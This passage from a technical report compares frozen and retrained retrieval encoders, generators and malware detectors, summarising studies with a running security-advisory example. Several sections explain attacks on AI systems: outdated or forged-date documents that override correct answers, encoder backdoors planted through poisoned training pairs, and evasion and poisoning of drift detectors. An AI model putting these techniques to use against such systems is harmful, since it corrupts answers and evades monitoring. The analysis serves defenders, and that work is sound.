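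Deletion is also simpler in a store, provided the operator finds every copy. For the confidential Halden draft, these may include its chunks and vectors, summaries based on it, cached responses, saved conversations and backups. Someone may be able to recover the text from a vector left behind. After the deletion, the team could use its own copy of the draft to run a membership attack on the system and check whether the answers still contain information from the draft. A clean result would not prove that every copy was gone, because the test can't detect an unused backup.

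If a model had also been trained on the draft, the team would have to retrain that model as well. Deleting the draft from the central store also doesn't remove it from a fixed snapshot on an analyst's laptop that never connects to the network.

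## Measurements of staleness in retrieval

Freezing also keeps out legitimate changes, and how much this reduces accuracy depends on which part of the system is old. Suppose Halden renames its gateway "Halden Edge", then warns in an advisory under the new name that version 4.2 did not fully fix the login bypass and that customers need 4.3.

If the index is old, it doesn't contain the advisory, so no model can retrieve it. If the index is live but the encoder is old, the encoder may associate "Edge" with a web browser and rank the advisory too low. If only the generator is old, it receives the right advisory but may still answer "4.2", because its training data listed that version as the fix.

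The team can fix the first problem in minutes by adding the document. The second may require a new encoder, and the third may require a new generator or a way to make the old one rely on the retrieved documents. A live index also creates another problem, because it still contains the earlier advisory recommending 4.2, which matches the question about as well as the new one.

### A year of changes to software documentation

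*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to search when a collection changes but the questions stay the same. It used 203 Stack Overflow questions about LangChain, a library for building applications with language models. Each question came with a list of the facts needed to answer it, 640 facts in all. The researchers took snapshots of ten software repositories in October 2024 and October 2025, and a language model judged which documents supported each fact.

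LangChain's own repository in the collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and its share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. The 2025 snapshot still supported all but one of the 640 facts, because other repositories covered the same material. For one question about an import error, the number of relevant documents rose from 12 to 26, and LlamaIndex, a competing library, replaced LangChain as the largest source.

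The researchers tested 13 encoders and BM25 on both snapshots, and the table shows six of these 14 systems. The first measure, α-nDCG@10, is higher when the first ten results cover many different facts and the most useful documents are near the top. Recall@50 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 50 results.

| System | α-nDCG@10, 2024 | α-nDCG@10, 2025 | Recall@50, 2024 | Recall@50, 2025 |
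|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.432 | 0.424 |
| Stella (1.5B) | 0.444 | 0.430 | 0.374 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.442 | 0.411 | 0.362 | 0.372 |
| Jina v4 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.381 | 0.379 |
| GTE (large) v1.5 | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.242 |
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.187 | 0.170 | 0.154 |

α-nDCG@10 fell for 12 of the 14 systems, and the average across all 14 fell from 0.408 to 0.386. Kuissi and colleagues write that most systems declined on both measures, but in their figures Recall@50 fell for only six and rose for seven. BM25 had the largest proportional drop in α-nDCG@10, at 18%. It has no neural weights to go out of date, so at least part of the general decline probably comes from changes in the collection rather than from ageing encoders.

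The study's main conclusion concerns the order of the systems, which it compares using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The 14 systems form 91 pairs. Only one pair (Stella 1.5B and the smallest Qwen3) changed order between the 2024 and 2025 rankings on Recall@50 (Kendall's τ = 0.978). Seven pairs changed order on α-nDCG@10 (τ = 0.846), and 14 did on Coverage@20, the share of facts covered by the first 20 results (τ = 0.692). A team could therefore have used the 2024 results to choose a good encoder for 2025.

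However, stable rankings don't prove that accuracy was stable. If every system lost half its accuracy, their order would not change and τ would be 1. Kuissi and colleagues did not retrain any encoders, so their results don't show how much accuracy an update would have gained. Their questions also date from 2023 and 2024, so they contain none of the new vocabulary that would be hardest for an old encoder. Because the facts come from old answers, the test cannot show whether those answers still work, and a leftover page of obsolete instructions would count as support.

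### Whether and when to retrain the encoder

Training an encoder on recent documents does not necessarily make it better at finding them. In *Evaluating RAG System Performance* (2024), Dige, Willes and Emerson set out to study how a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, affects generators and encoders. They compared different cutoffs only for generators. For encoders, they trained an existing model, BGE, on 500 Ontario court decisions from April to August 2024, then tested it on questions about 100 decisions from September.

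With Llama-3-8B as the generator, training the encoder changed the score for correct answers from 0.524 to 0.537, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. When the researchers also trained the generator on the court decisions, training the encoder lowered the score from 0.580 to 0.552. They suspect that the encoder fit too closely to its training examples. This small experiment tested only one encoder, but it shows that a newer encoder is not always better than the frozen one it replaces.

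An operator would therefore like to know in advance when retraining is worthwhile. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, propose a test called GradNormIR, which needs only the new documents and no user queries. It measures how strongly training on a document would change the encoder's weights. The test works as follows:

1. Treat the new document d as if it were a query, and randomly blank out 2% of its internal representation.
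2. Assume that the eight documents closest to it are relevant.
3. For each of these, choose four similar documents from the rest of the collection and assume that they are not relevant.
4. Calculate the training loss L for each of the eight groups, and average the size of its gradient:

score(d) = (1/8) Σ ‖∇L(d, dᵢ⁺)‖, summed over the eight relevant documents dᵢ⁺.

If the encoder represents the document well, blanking out a small part hardly changes which documents are closest, and the gradient is small. The gradient is large when the encoder represents the document badly and is more likely to retrieve the wrong neighbours. The test flags a document if its score exceeds the typical value for 3,000 documents of a familiar kind, and recommends an update if it flags more than half of a new collection.

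The flagged documents were harder to find, but often only slightly. In tests on ten BEIR datasets, queries using the BGE encoder retrieved 73.5% of all relevant documents and 65.0% of the flagged ones. For three other encoders, the difference was 4 to 5 percentage points. The flag is therefore a weak guide to any single document, though it may still be useful for a large batch.

Ko and colleagues then added the ten datasets one at a time and compared three policies for the Contriever encoder: freezing it, retraining it on every new dataset, and retraining it only when GradNormIR recommended an update, which happened six times. For each dataset, they measured recall as a percentage of the recall achieved by an encoder trained on that dataset alone. The frozen encoder fell to around 80%, while the updated ones stayed around 90%. From the sixth dataset onwards, retraining only when recommended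 gave better results than retraining every time, so some of the extra training made retrieval worse.

Ten points is a substantial loss from freezing, but the datasets arrived in alphabetical order rather than by date, moving from debate arguments to claims about climate change to encyclopedia entries. The experiment therefore measures the effect of moving to new subjects, which is probably a much larger change than a year of gateway advisories would bring. Studies of malware detectors come closer to measuring drift over years.

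GradNormIR also can't detect drift in the queries. If people start using "Harris" to mean a different person, the documents alone may not reveal it, and Ko and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected queries can still cause failures. The test is slow. Checking 15,000 documents with Contriever took two hours and 45 minutes on four graphics processors, although a 10% sample gave similar results. A security team should be careful about letting the test start training automatically, because an attacker who can publish many unusual documents might be able to trigger an update.

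### Why a new encoder makes old vectors incompatible

Replacing the encoder can also make search return the wrong texts, because the new encoder's vectors may not match those already in the index. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the old encoder gives texts about gateways the vector (1, 0) and texts about printers (0, 1). A new encoder separates the two subjects equally well, but gives gateways (0, 1) and printers (1, 0). Search works if the same encoder produces both the query and the index vectors, but fails if the two encoders are mixed. A new query about gateways has a dot product of 0 with the old gateway vectors and 1 with the old printer vectors, so the search returns texts about printers.

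This can happen because training rewards an encoder only for the similarities between texts that it encodes itself, regardless of which direction represents which subject. An encoder that starts from the old weights usually changes less, but the differences can still build up over several updates.

*Query Drift Compensation* measures this build-up by training an encoder on one large dataset after another. The encoder became worse at earlier tasks because its vectors had drifted. The study uses two remedies. During training, distillation keeps the new query and document vectors close to those of the old encoder. At query time, the system projects each new query vector back into the old vector space to search the existing index. Together, they reduced forgetting and significantly improved retrieval without re-encoding any old documents.

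A simple version of such a projection encodes a sample of queries x with both encoders, finds the average difference, and subtracts it from each new query:

q′ = E_new(q) − average of [E_new(x) − E_old(x)].

This works if training has moved all query vectors in roughly the same direction. It would fail in the gateway and printer example, where the two differences cancel out, so the system would need a more general transformation.

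Correcting the queries cannot improve the document vectors, though. If the old encoder placed the Halden Edge advisory among pages about web browsers, the advisory stays there until the team re-encodes it. New documents benefit from the new encoder only if their vectors are also compatible with the old index.

The benefit of avoiding re-indexing depends mostly on the size of the collection. At an assumed rate of 100 documents per second, re-encoding 300,000 advisories would take 50 minutes, while re-encoding ten billion web pages would take more than three years. Avoiding re-indexing is therefore a weak reason to freeze the advisory tool's encoder, unless the team wants to update the encoder many times a day.

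### Learning new facts or looking them up

Updating a generator's weights is another way to give a system new facts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open language models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, further on web pages collected after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They then tested the models on questions drawn from daily news before and after those cutoffs.

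After training on newer web pages, the models' average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.043 for questions about events after the cutoff and by 0.027 for questions about earlier events. The largest gain on newer events was 0.09, for OLMo2-7B, while the smallest Llama model became slightly worse. Across 13 general tests, every model's average accuracy stayed within 0.01 of the original. Öncel and colleagues conclude that this training does not cause catastrophic forgetting.

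These averages obscure many changes in individual answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The next table gives the percentage of true-or-false questions on which each model's answer changed in each direction.

| Model | After cutoff: wrong to right | After cutoff: right to wrong | Before cutoff: wrong to right | Before cutoff: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 9.3 |
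| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 13.1 |
| OLMo2-1B | 21.5 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 10.2 |

Some of these changes must be guesses that came out differently, since a model that knows nothing still gets about half of true-or-false questions right. But whatever the cause, a user who relied on a correct answer before the update may get a wrong one afterwards, and an operator who checks only the average would miss this.

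The choice of training data also partly explains the results on older events. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each collection were new. The rest were revisited pages from earlier collections, so the models saw much of the old material again. If the advisory team trained a generator only on this month's advisories, there would be no such repetition to help it retain earlier material.

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use a new fact, not only repeat it. The facts compare cancer treatments, such as one drug combination being inferior to another for a certain type of patient. The study gave five models 283 such updates from 2025 onwards, in 48 weekly batches, and compared 12 ways of adding them. Some methods edited or retrained the weights, and three retrieved the evidence when a question came in.

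Most methods worked well when the test repeated or rephrased the original question, but less well when the question named the two treatments in reverse order. None of the methods, including retrieval, meaningfully improved the model's answers when it had to compare treatments in its own words or recommend one. In the Halden example, a tool might correctly answer that 4.3 fixes the bypass but still recommend 4.2 in an upgrade plan. It was also difficult to add new facts while keeping those from earlier weeks and leaving unrelated knowledge intact.

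Retrieval still has a large advantage for simple questions about recent facts. *OKBench* (2025), which generates questions from recent news, found that models of all sizes did poorly from memory alone and that larger ones did only slightly better. These results suggest that good retrieval may matter more than model size for fresh information. In the Ontario experiment, training the generator raised its score on the September decisions from 0.291 to 0.356, while retrieval without training raised it to 0.524. Combining the two gave the highest score, 0.580.

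### When an old generator receives new documents

Good retrieval can make up for most of the disadvantage of an older generator. Dige and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4, with cutoffs of April and December 2023, on questions about news from September to December 2023. Without retrieval, the older version scored 0.292 and the newer one 0.377. With the news articles in the index, they scored 0.500 and 0.514.

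Newer commercial generators also have old training data. *ECP-Bench* (2026) lists published cutoffs of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Freezing a generator adds to the age of its data, which may already be more than a year.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models with web search on 225 facts that had changed after their cutoffs, such as who runs a company or which club an athlete plays for. In a controlled test with 223 of these facts, each model received the same ten search results, and at least one page had the current answer. The models could read the short extracts in the results or open the pages. On open questions, 86% to 95% of the answers they gave were correct.

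When models opened no page and relied only on the extracts, 6.4% of their answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. Models may open pages more often for easier questions, so this difference alone doesn't prove that opening pages helps. But another test put the current page directly into the prompt for a set of sports claims. Gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page, and in none when it received the page. For the smaller Qwen3-8b, the number fell only from 16 to 8 out of 49.

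Qwen3-8b's failures when the page was in its prompt are the clearest examples of errors caused by an old generator, since neither the index nor the search was at fault. For the stronger models, the easier solution is to give them the whole document, which the advisory tool could do by passing complete advisories to the generator instead of short extracts.

### Outdated documents that override correct answers

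A generator that readily accepts new documents may also accept old ones that no longer apply. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, using 317 cases from medicine, law, software and online platform policies in which official advice or rules had changed. Despite the name, stale-document poisoning involves no attacker, only a document that was correct when written and is now outdated.

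They counted an answer as poisoned only if the model was right without any document and wrong after receiving the outdated one:

poisoning rate = correct answers that the outdated document overturned / all answers that were correct without it.

The researchers presented the outdated advice in several ways. The neutral version gave only the advice and its year. The strongest version described the document as the "most current" one and included an instruction to follow it even if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each version overturned in two smaller models.

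| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36.0 | 76.0 | 30.2 | 66.0 |
| Law | 43.6 | 61.8 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Software | 29.2 | 35.4 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Platform policy | 40.5 | 54.1 | 14.6 | 41.7 |

Larger models were not reliably safer. When instructed to follow the document, Llama-3.1-70B abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers. GPT-5.5 answered most of the questions correctly without help, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. In software, the subject closest to the advisory tool, an outdated document overturned only 2 of its 18 correct answers, though this sample is too small for a reliable rate.

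On the medical questions, the instruction to follow the document roughly doubled the poisoning rate. In a separate comparison, adding it to the neutral version raised the rate from 37% to 75% for Qwen and from 30% to 66% for Llama. Calling the document "most current" made no detectable difference once the instruction was included. Many RAG systems tell the generator to answer only from the retrieved documents, to prevent fabrication. These results suggest that such instructions make a clean, current corpus more important.

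When given a current document, the same models corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had gotten wrong without one. The test documents were single short statements, though, and a real advisory might contain other signs that it was out of date.

Showing the models the dates was not enough to make them use the dates properly. In 50 cases, each model received the same old document with two different dates for the question, one from before the advice changed and one from after. It should have followed the document only for the earlier date. Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50 and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved much less.

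The advisory tool would therefore work better if the old advisory had a line saying that a newer one replaced it on 9 June, so that the tool didn't have to rely on the publication date. Someone or something has to establish that the newer advisory replaces the old one, and the vendor often knows this best.

### Recency rules and false dates

An operator could instead rank newer documents higher, so that the generator never receives the outdated one. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simple recency rule in an idealised setting with correct dates. It reduced poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude. They warn that this is not a realistic estimate of how well the defence would work.

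Their more realistic test used an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question. A re-ranker took the four best matches and gave each one the score

0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says that it replaces earlier advice.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The next table shows the percentage of questions with poisoned answers before and after the researchers added the re-ranker.

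| Subject and generator | Correct dates: before | Correct dates: after | No dates: before | No dates: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. These rates cover every question, including those that the generator would have got wrong without a document, so they aren't comparable with the earlier poisoning rates. The formula may partly explain the weak result. If an index covers 40 years, a document that is two years newer gains only 0.025 points, so an outdated document still ranks higher if its similarity is more than 0.05 higher.

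When the researchers deliberately assigned incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any of the four subjects. It would have done better by ignoring the dates. This shows how much damage false dates can do, but not how easily an attacker could get a system to accept them, because the researchers set the dates themselves and did not test an attacker who forges a recent date.

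The scoring formula suggests the attack could work. Suppose the advisory tool's index covers 2016 to 2026 and contains a genuine Halden advisory from 2025. An attacker plants a false one dated 2026 that claims to replace it. The false advisory gains 0.05 points for its date and 0.1 for its claim, so the genuine one ranks higher only if its similarity to the question exceeds the false one's by more than 0.3. A false advisory that copies most of the genuine one would easily stay within that margin.

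The attacker may not need to forge a date, because a false advisory published today is newer than last year's genuine one. Recording when the system first collected each document, as with Wang and Feizi's birth dates, prevents false publication dates but still favors the newest document. An attacker who wants machines to stay on version 4.2 could also repost Halden's original advisory as a new page. Every sentence would come from the vendor, so a check on the wording would find nothing wrong.

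A safer rule would let a document replace an earlier one only if both come from the same verified source. Halden could then withdraw its own advice, but a stranger could not replace it by publishing something newer. The rule would not help if an attacker took over the vendor's account, and it would also prevent an independent researcher's correct report that 4.2 was still vulnerable from replacing the vendor's advisory. The tool could show such a report alongside the advisory and mark the conflict for an analyst to resolve.

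## Long-run comparisons of static and retrained malware detectors

Malware researchers have compared frozen and retrained models on more than a decade of dated samples, much longer than the one-year test on software documentation. The samples also come from adversaries who adapt. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trident* that malware authors often submit early versions of a program to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, then revise it until no scanner detects it.

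Malware detectors classify programs rather than rank documents, so their accuracy figures do not transfer to retrieval. The detectors can still show how quickly a frozen model loses accuracy when attackers try to evade it, and how often an operator has to retrain it to prevent that.

### Three schedules on the same malware

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, used 23,190 samples of Android malware with dates from 2005 to 2020. The samples came from the five largest families (groups of related malicious programs) in a collection called KronoDroid. The researchers put each family in date order and divided it into batches of 50, with 30 samples for training and 20 for testing. The classifier had to tell this family from a second one, for which the samples stayed the same throughout. They compared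 three schedules:

- **Static:** train one classifier on the first batch and use it for every later batch.
- **Periodic:** train a new classifier on every batch.
- **Drift-triggered:** train a new classifier only when a drift detector reports that the data have changed.

The static and periodic schedules took 80 experiments each, one for each combination of 20 family pairings and four kinds of classifier. The researchers ran the drift-triggered schedule with three different drift detectors, which took another 240 experiments, for a total of 400. The table gives the average results for a small neural network.

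| Schedule | Accuracy (%) | Reduction in models trained, compared with periodic |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.5 | Only one model trained |
| Periodic | 96.7 | None |
| Drift-triggered, one-class support vector machine | 94.9 | Over 65% |
| Drift-triggered, clustering | 94.8 | Over 58% |
| Drift-triggered, statistical test | 93.8 | Over 69% |

The best drift-triggered schedule kept 87% of the gain from periodic retraining with about a third of the training. The other classifiers also benefited from retraining. With periodic retraining, the worst of the four averaged 93.3%, compared with 84.2% for the best static one.

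The 14-point gap between the static and periodic classifiers probably overstates how much freezing hurts performance. For each classifier, the researchers tried up to 100 settings and kept the one that did best on the test samples. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on accuracy, but argue that the comparison is fair because they treated all three schedules alike. However, they tuned the static classifier only on the first batch, whereas they tuned each periodic classifier on the same samples they used to score it. The static classifier also learned from just 60 samples, 30 from each family, and one with more training data might lose accuracy more slowly.

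The study also doesn't show how often an ageing model would let malware through or block a harmless program, because its models only had to tell different kinds of malware apart.

### How a drift detector decides

The most accurate drift-triggered schedule used a one-class support vector machine. This model learns a boundary around most of the samples in a batch and treats the rest as outliers. It needs no labels and works as follows:

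1. Fit the boundary to the first batch and calculate r₀ = outliers / inliers.
2. Apply the same boundary to the next batch and calculate r₁.
3. If |r₁ − r₀| is above a chosen threshold, report drift, train a new classifier on the new batch and fit a new boundary to it.
4. Otherwise, keep the old classifier and boundary, and move on to the next batch.

Suppose 5 of the first 50 samples are outliers, so the ratio of outliers to other samples is r₀ = 5/45 = 0.11. If the next 50 include 15 outliers, r₁ = 15/35 = 0.43. The difference is 0.32, which would trigger retraining at a threshold of 0.2.

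The detector does not measure whether the classifier has become less accurate, so it can trigger retraining after a harmless change and miss a harmful one that leaves the proportion of outliers about the same. As with the GradNormIR test for encoders, an attacker could also trigger retraining on purpose, in this example by supplying the ten additional outliers.

### Other malware, other detectors

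Mishra and Stamp had already found a similar pattern with the clustering detector in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025). Drift-triggered retraining required 256 models, 39% fewer than the 423 required by periodic retraining, and reduced average accuracy by less than 1%. The two studies are not independent, because both used KronoDroid and Stamp worked on both. The neural network was the weakest classifier in the 2025 study but the strongest under periodic retraining in the 2026 study, which suggests that the results depend heavily on tuning.

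In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) studied the more practical task of distinguishing malware from harmless apps. They trained three published detectors on apps from 2012 and tested them on apps from each quarter from 2013 to 2019. They scored each detector by averaging the share of malware it caught and the share of harmless apps it accepted. Retraining the detectors every quarter improved their scores by 15% to 23% compared with leaving them static.

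The drift-triggered schedule needed seven or eight retrainings instead of 28 and lowered the score by an average of 2.3%. It used the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up how far recent scores have fallen below their earlier average and triggers retraining when the total passes a threshold, in this case 0.02. If a detector had averaged 0.85 and then scored 0.82, that 0.03 drop alone would trigger retraining. An operator needs correct labels for recent apps to calculate these scores, even in quarters without retraining, so the method reduces training more than labelling.

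All three studies show that retraining helps but doesn't have to happen at every opportunity. *Trident* shows that the evidence a frozen detector uses also affects how fast it gets worse. Saul and colleagues used BODMAS, a dated collection of Windows programs, training on samples up to September 2019 and testing on samples from the following year. One classifier used properties of the file itself, such as its size and the functions it imports. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year. New kinds of malware caused only part of this drop. Even among families in the training data, the share of malware the classifier missed rose from 3.6% in the first test month to 15.3% in the last.

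Their own system, Trident, combines the same classifier with records of what each program does in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. A language model writes detection rules from these records, and the researchers discard any rule that matches a harmless program in the training data. Trident then takes a majority vote among the file classifier, the rules and the language model's judgement. Without retraining, its F1 score was still 0.975 at the end of the year. Malware authors can easily change a file's properties, but it is harder for them to change what the program does and still achieve their purpose.

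However, Trident was only partly frozen in 2019. Its language model's training data ran to January 2025 and may have included information about the later malware, or even the test samples. To check for this, Saul and colleagues wrote new rules from 4,307 malicious programs first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 others from the same year. The rules caught 93.9%, about the same as on the older data, so memorised samples probably don't explain the result. But because the rules and the test samples came from the same period, this check doesn't show how well the rules would work on later malware.

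### The drift detector as a second target

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a drift detector that decides when to retrain the classifier and also ranks new programs by how unusual they are. Analysts inspect the 500 most unusual, and the operator adds such programs to the training data. Malware therefore has to get past both the classifier and the detector. The attacker knows 10% of the original training samples and uses them to build substitute models, then looks for one set of changes that will disguise many malicious programs without breaking them.

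On BODMAS, small changes of this kind fooled the classifier for 77.7% of malicious programs, and large ones fooled it for 100%. But large changes could lower the share of programs that got past both the classifier and one drift detector, CADE.

In a simplified example, programs lie on a line, with typical harmless programs at 0, typical malware at 10 and the classifier's boundary at 5. The detector flags any program more than 3 away from both 0 and 10.

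| Where the changes move the malware | Classifier | Drift detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fooled | Flags it |
| 1 | Fooled | Fooled |
| −6 | Fooled | Flags it |

The classifier checks only which side of the boundary a program is on, so the attacker can't go too far. CADE measures how close a program is to the centre of a known class. With d as this distance and m as the median distance for training samples of that class, its score is

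anomaly = |d − m| / (b × m),

where b is a constant. CADE uses the lowest score across the classes, so a program counts as unusual only if it fits none of them. Large changes can produce combinations of features that the detector has never seen in any program, harmless or malicious.

A second detector, Transcendent, was easier to fool with large changes. It measures distance from the boundary between the classes, so it would treat the program at −6 as clearly harmless. The protection therefore depends on how a detector measures unusualness, and an attacker who knows the measure can adjust the changes to suit it.

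Adding unusual programs to the training data also gives attackers a way to poison the classifier. They can alter harmless programs, which the operator then correctly labels as harmless. Training on these programs can create a backdoor, like the one built from grammar errors, that lets through malware with the same alterations. A detector that selects the most unusual programs for training may select the altered ones more often. Yang and colleagues did not measure this effect, because they assumed that every program added to the training data was poisoned.

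Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With 1,000 poisoned programs in a training set of about 36,000, the success rate against the classifier alone rose from 77.7% to 85.5%. Large changes succeeded every time even without poisoning.

Adding more poison sometimes made the combined attack less successful. These detectors compress each program into a few numbers and learn to reconstruct it from them. To distinguish many similar poisoned programs, a detector may have to spread them out, which can move the disguised malware away from the centre of the harmless programs. In one small detector, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 raised the malware's average distance from that centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. In a larger detector trained on the same data, the distance fell slightly, so an operator can't rely on this effect.

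Choosing training samples at random would stop the detector from favouring poisoned programs. Saul and colleagues report that random selection worked about as well as more complex methods on BODMAS, so it may reduce accuracy only slightly. Attackers could still get poison into a random sample by submitting many programs.

### Late, costly and incorrect labels

Retraining requires someone to label new programs as malicious or benign, and none of these comparisons measured the effect of waiting for those labels. Berruz Chungata and colleagues trained on the first 30 samples of a batch and tested on the next 20, as if the labels were available immediately. In their largest malware family, a batch spanned 24 days on average. If labels took that long to arrive, the newest usable classifier would typically be one batch older than in the experiment.

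If an operator retrains every T days and labels take D days to arrive, the newest training data are between D and D + T days old while a classifier is in use. With monthly retraining and a two-week label delay, their average age is 29 days, compared with 15 if there were no delay. Retraining more often can't reduce that average below 14 days.

Labelling every new program may not be necessary. Molina-Coronado and colleagues retrained three detectors every quarter and compared several ways of choosing which apps to label. The table shows the detectors' average score.

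| Selection method | 15% labelled | 45% labelled | 70% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain predictions | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CADE | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| HICL, a later method related to CADE | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One representative per group of similar apps | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Two of the methods matched the score of 0.80 from labelling everything, with less than half the labels. The last method saves work by giving every app in a group the same label as its representative. This mislabelled only 0.05% of apps in an experiment where nobody was trying to exploit it, but an attacker might be able to place malware in a group with a harmless representative.

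The labels were also cleaner than an operator could expect for new apps. Molina-Coronado and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no scanner on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least seven did. They discarded apps flagged by one to six scanners, which removed some of the hardest cases from both training and testing. On the day a new app appears, the same rule would label malware as harmless if no scanner recognised it yet. Malware writers who revise their code until no scanner detects it would therefore also add false labels to the training data.

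### How much poisoning would cancel the gain

Over the BODMAS test year, the static file classifier caught an average of 93.6% of malware. Saul and colleagues also retrained it each month with labels for 1% of the previous month's programs, which raised the average to 95.8%. The static version therefore missed 22 more of every 1,000 malicious programs than the retrained one, and the gap was larger towards the end of the year.

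The retrained classifier learned from correctly labelled data that nobody had deliberately poisoned. If an attacker had planted a backdoor that let through all malware carrying a trigger, the retrained classifier would have caught less malware overall than the static one once more than 2.3% of the malware carried the trigger. This assumes that the static classifier would have caught the triggered malware at its usual rate.

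That assumption may be too favourable to the static classifier. In tests by Yang and colleagues, small changes to malware fooled the classifier 77.7% of the time without poisoning and 85.5% with it. If those rates applied here, the trigger would have to appear in about 22% of malware to cancel the gain from retraining. This estimate is almost ten times the earlier one because the result depends on how well the static classifier resists the same disguised malware. Neither estimate is a forecast, since the two studies used different classifiers. None of these studies compared static and retrained detectors under the same poisoning attack over time.

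## What deployed systems and observed attacks show

Almost all the evidence so far comes from experiments. Some companies have also described how they run their search products, and security researchers have started to count real-world attempts to manipulate AI assistants.

### Glean's encoder for every customer

Glean sells a search tool and an assistant that cover a company's documents, messages and code. It trains a separate encoder for each customer because employees use acronyms and project names that a general encoder was not trained on. The most detailed account of this is jxnl.co's *Fine-Tuning Embedding Models for Enterprise RAG*, a write-up of a guest lecture by Manav Rathod, a software engineer at Glean.

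Glean typically starts with a version of BERT, a small language model. It hides words in the customer's documents and trains the model to predict them, which teaches it the customer's vocabulary without labels. It then turns the model into an encoder by training it on pairs of texts that belong together. The table lists the main sources of these pairs. Its second column is inferred from the design, not from recorded attacks.

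| Source of training pairs | Who could influence it |
|---|---|
| The title of a document and passages from its body | Anyone who can add a document |
| Documents that link to each other | Anyone who can add a link |
| Documents that one person opens within a short time | Any user who can open both |
| Searches and the results that users click | Any user of the search tool |
| Slack messages that colleagues mark with a thumbs-up | Any member of the channel |
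| Questions that a language model writes about popular documents | Anyone who can edit a popular document |

Most of these people work for the customer, so an outsider would usually need a stolen account. One account might not be enough, because the backdoor triggered by grammar errors required a fifth of the training pairs, which would be hard for one employee of a large company to supply. A small company with few documents and clicks would be easier to attack.

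Glean retrains its encoders every month and re-encodes all of the customer's content each time. Rathod explains that a new concept rarely becomes very important to a company within a month. This is less true for the advisory tool, because a flaw can become urgent on the day a vendor discloses it. But the tool may not need a new encoder to find the advisory. Rathod estimates that matching words and favouring recent documents is enough for 60% to 70% of company searches, and a keyword search can find "Halden Edge" as soon as the advisory enters the index.

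A monthly schedule also leaves time for an update gate. Glean runs what Rathod calls unit tests, small sets of queries that each check one behaviour, such as whether the encoder treats two phrasings of a question alike. Engineers can use them to find a weak encoder without reading the customer's documents. But the tests would probably miss a backdoor, because the grammar-error backdoor hardly changed the results for ordinary questions.

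Glean's customers don't share encoders, so one company's data can't leak to another through the weights. The separation between employees of the same company is weaker. Glean checks permissions only after searching the whole collection, which can reveal that confidential documents exist. If it also trains the encoder on restricted documents, permissions don't apply to what the encoder has learned from those documents.

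### How much the updates help

According to jxnl.co's *Why Glean Builds Custom Embedding Models for Every Customer* (2025), Glean typically sees a 20% improvement in search performance after six months of learning from users and adapting to changes in the customer's company. The lecture's host relays this as Glean's own claim and gives no metric, baseline or method.

If the 20% improvement refers to all searches, it is hard to reconcile with Rathod's other estimate. If basic search handles 65% of queries and the encoder at first handles half of the rest, 82.5% succeed. A 20% improvement would raise this to 99%. The claim more likely refers to something narrower, such as the ranking quality of vector search alone.

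A 20% gain, even if well documented, would measure the loss from freezing only if the baseline were an encoder frozen after its first training on the customer's data. Glean's *Unlocking the Power of Vector Search in Enterprise* separates two benefits in words, one from the initial training on company language and another that grows the longer a customer stays.

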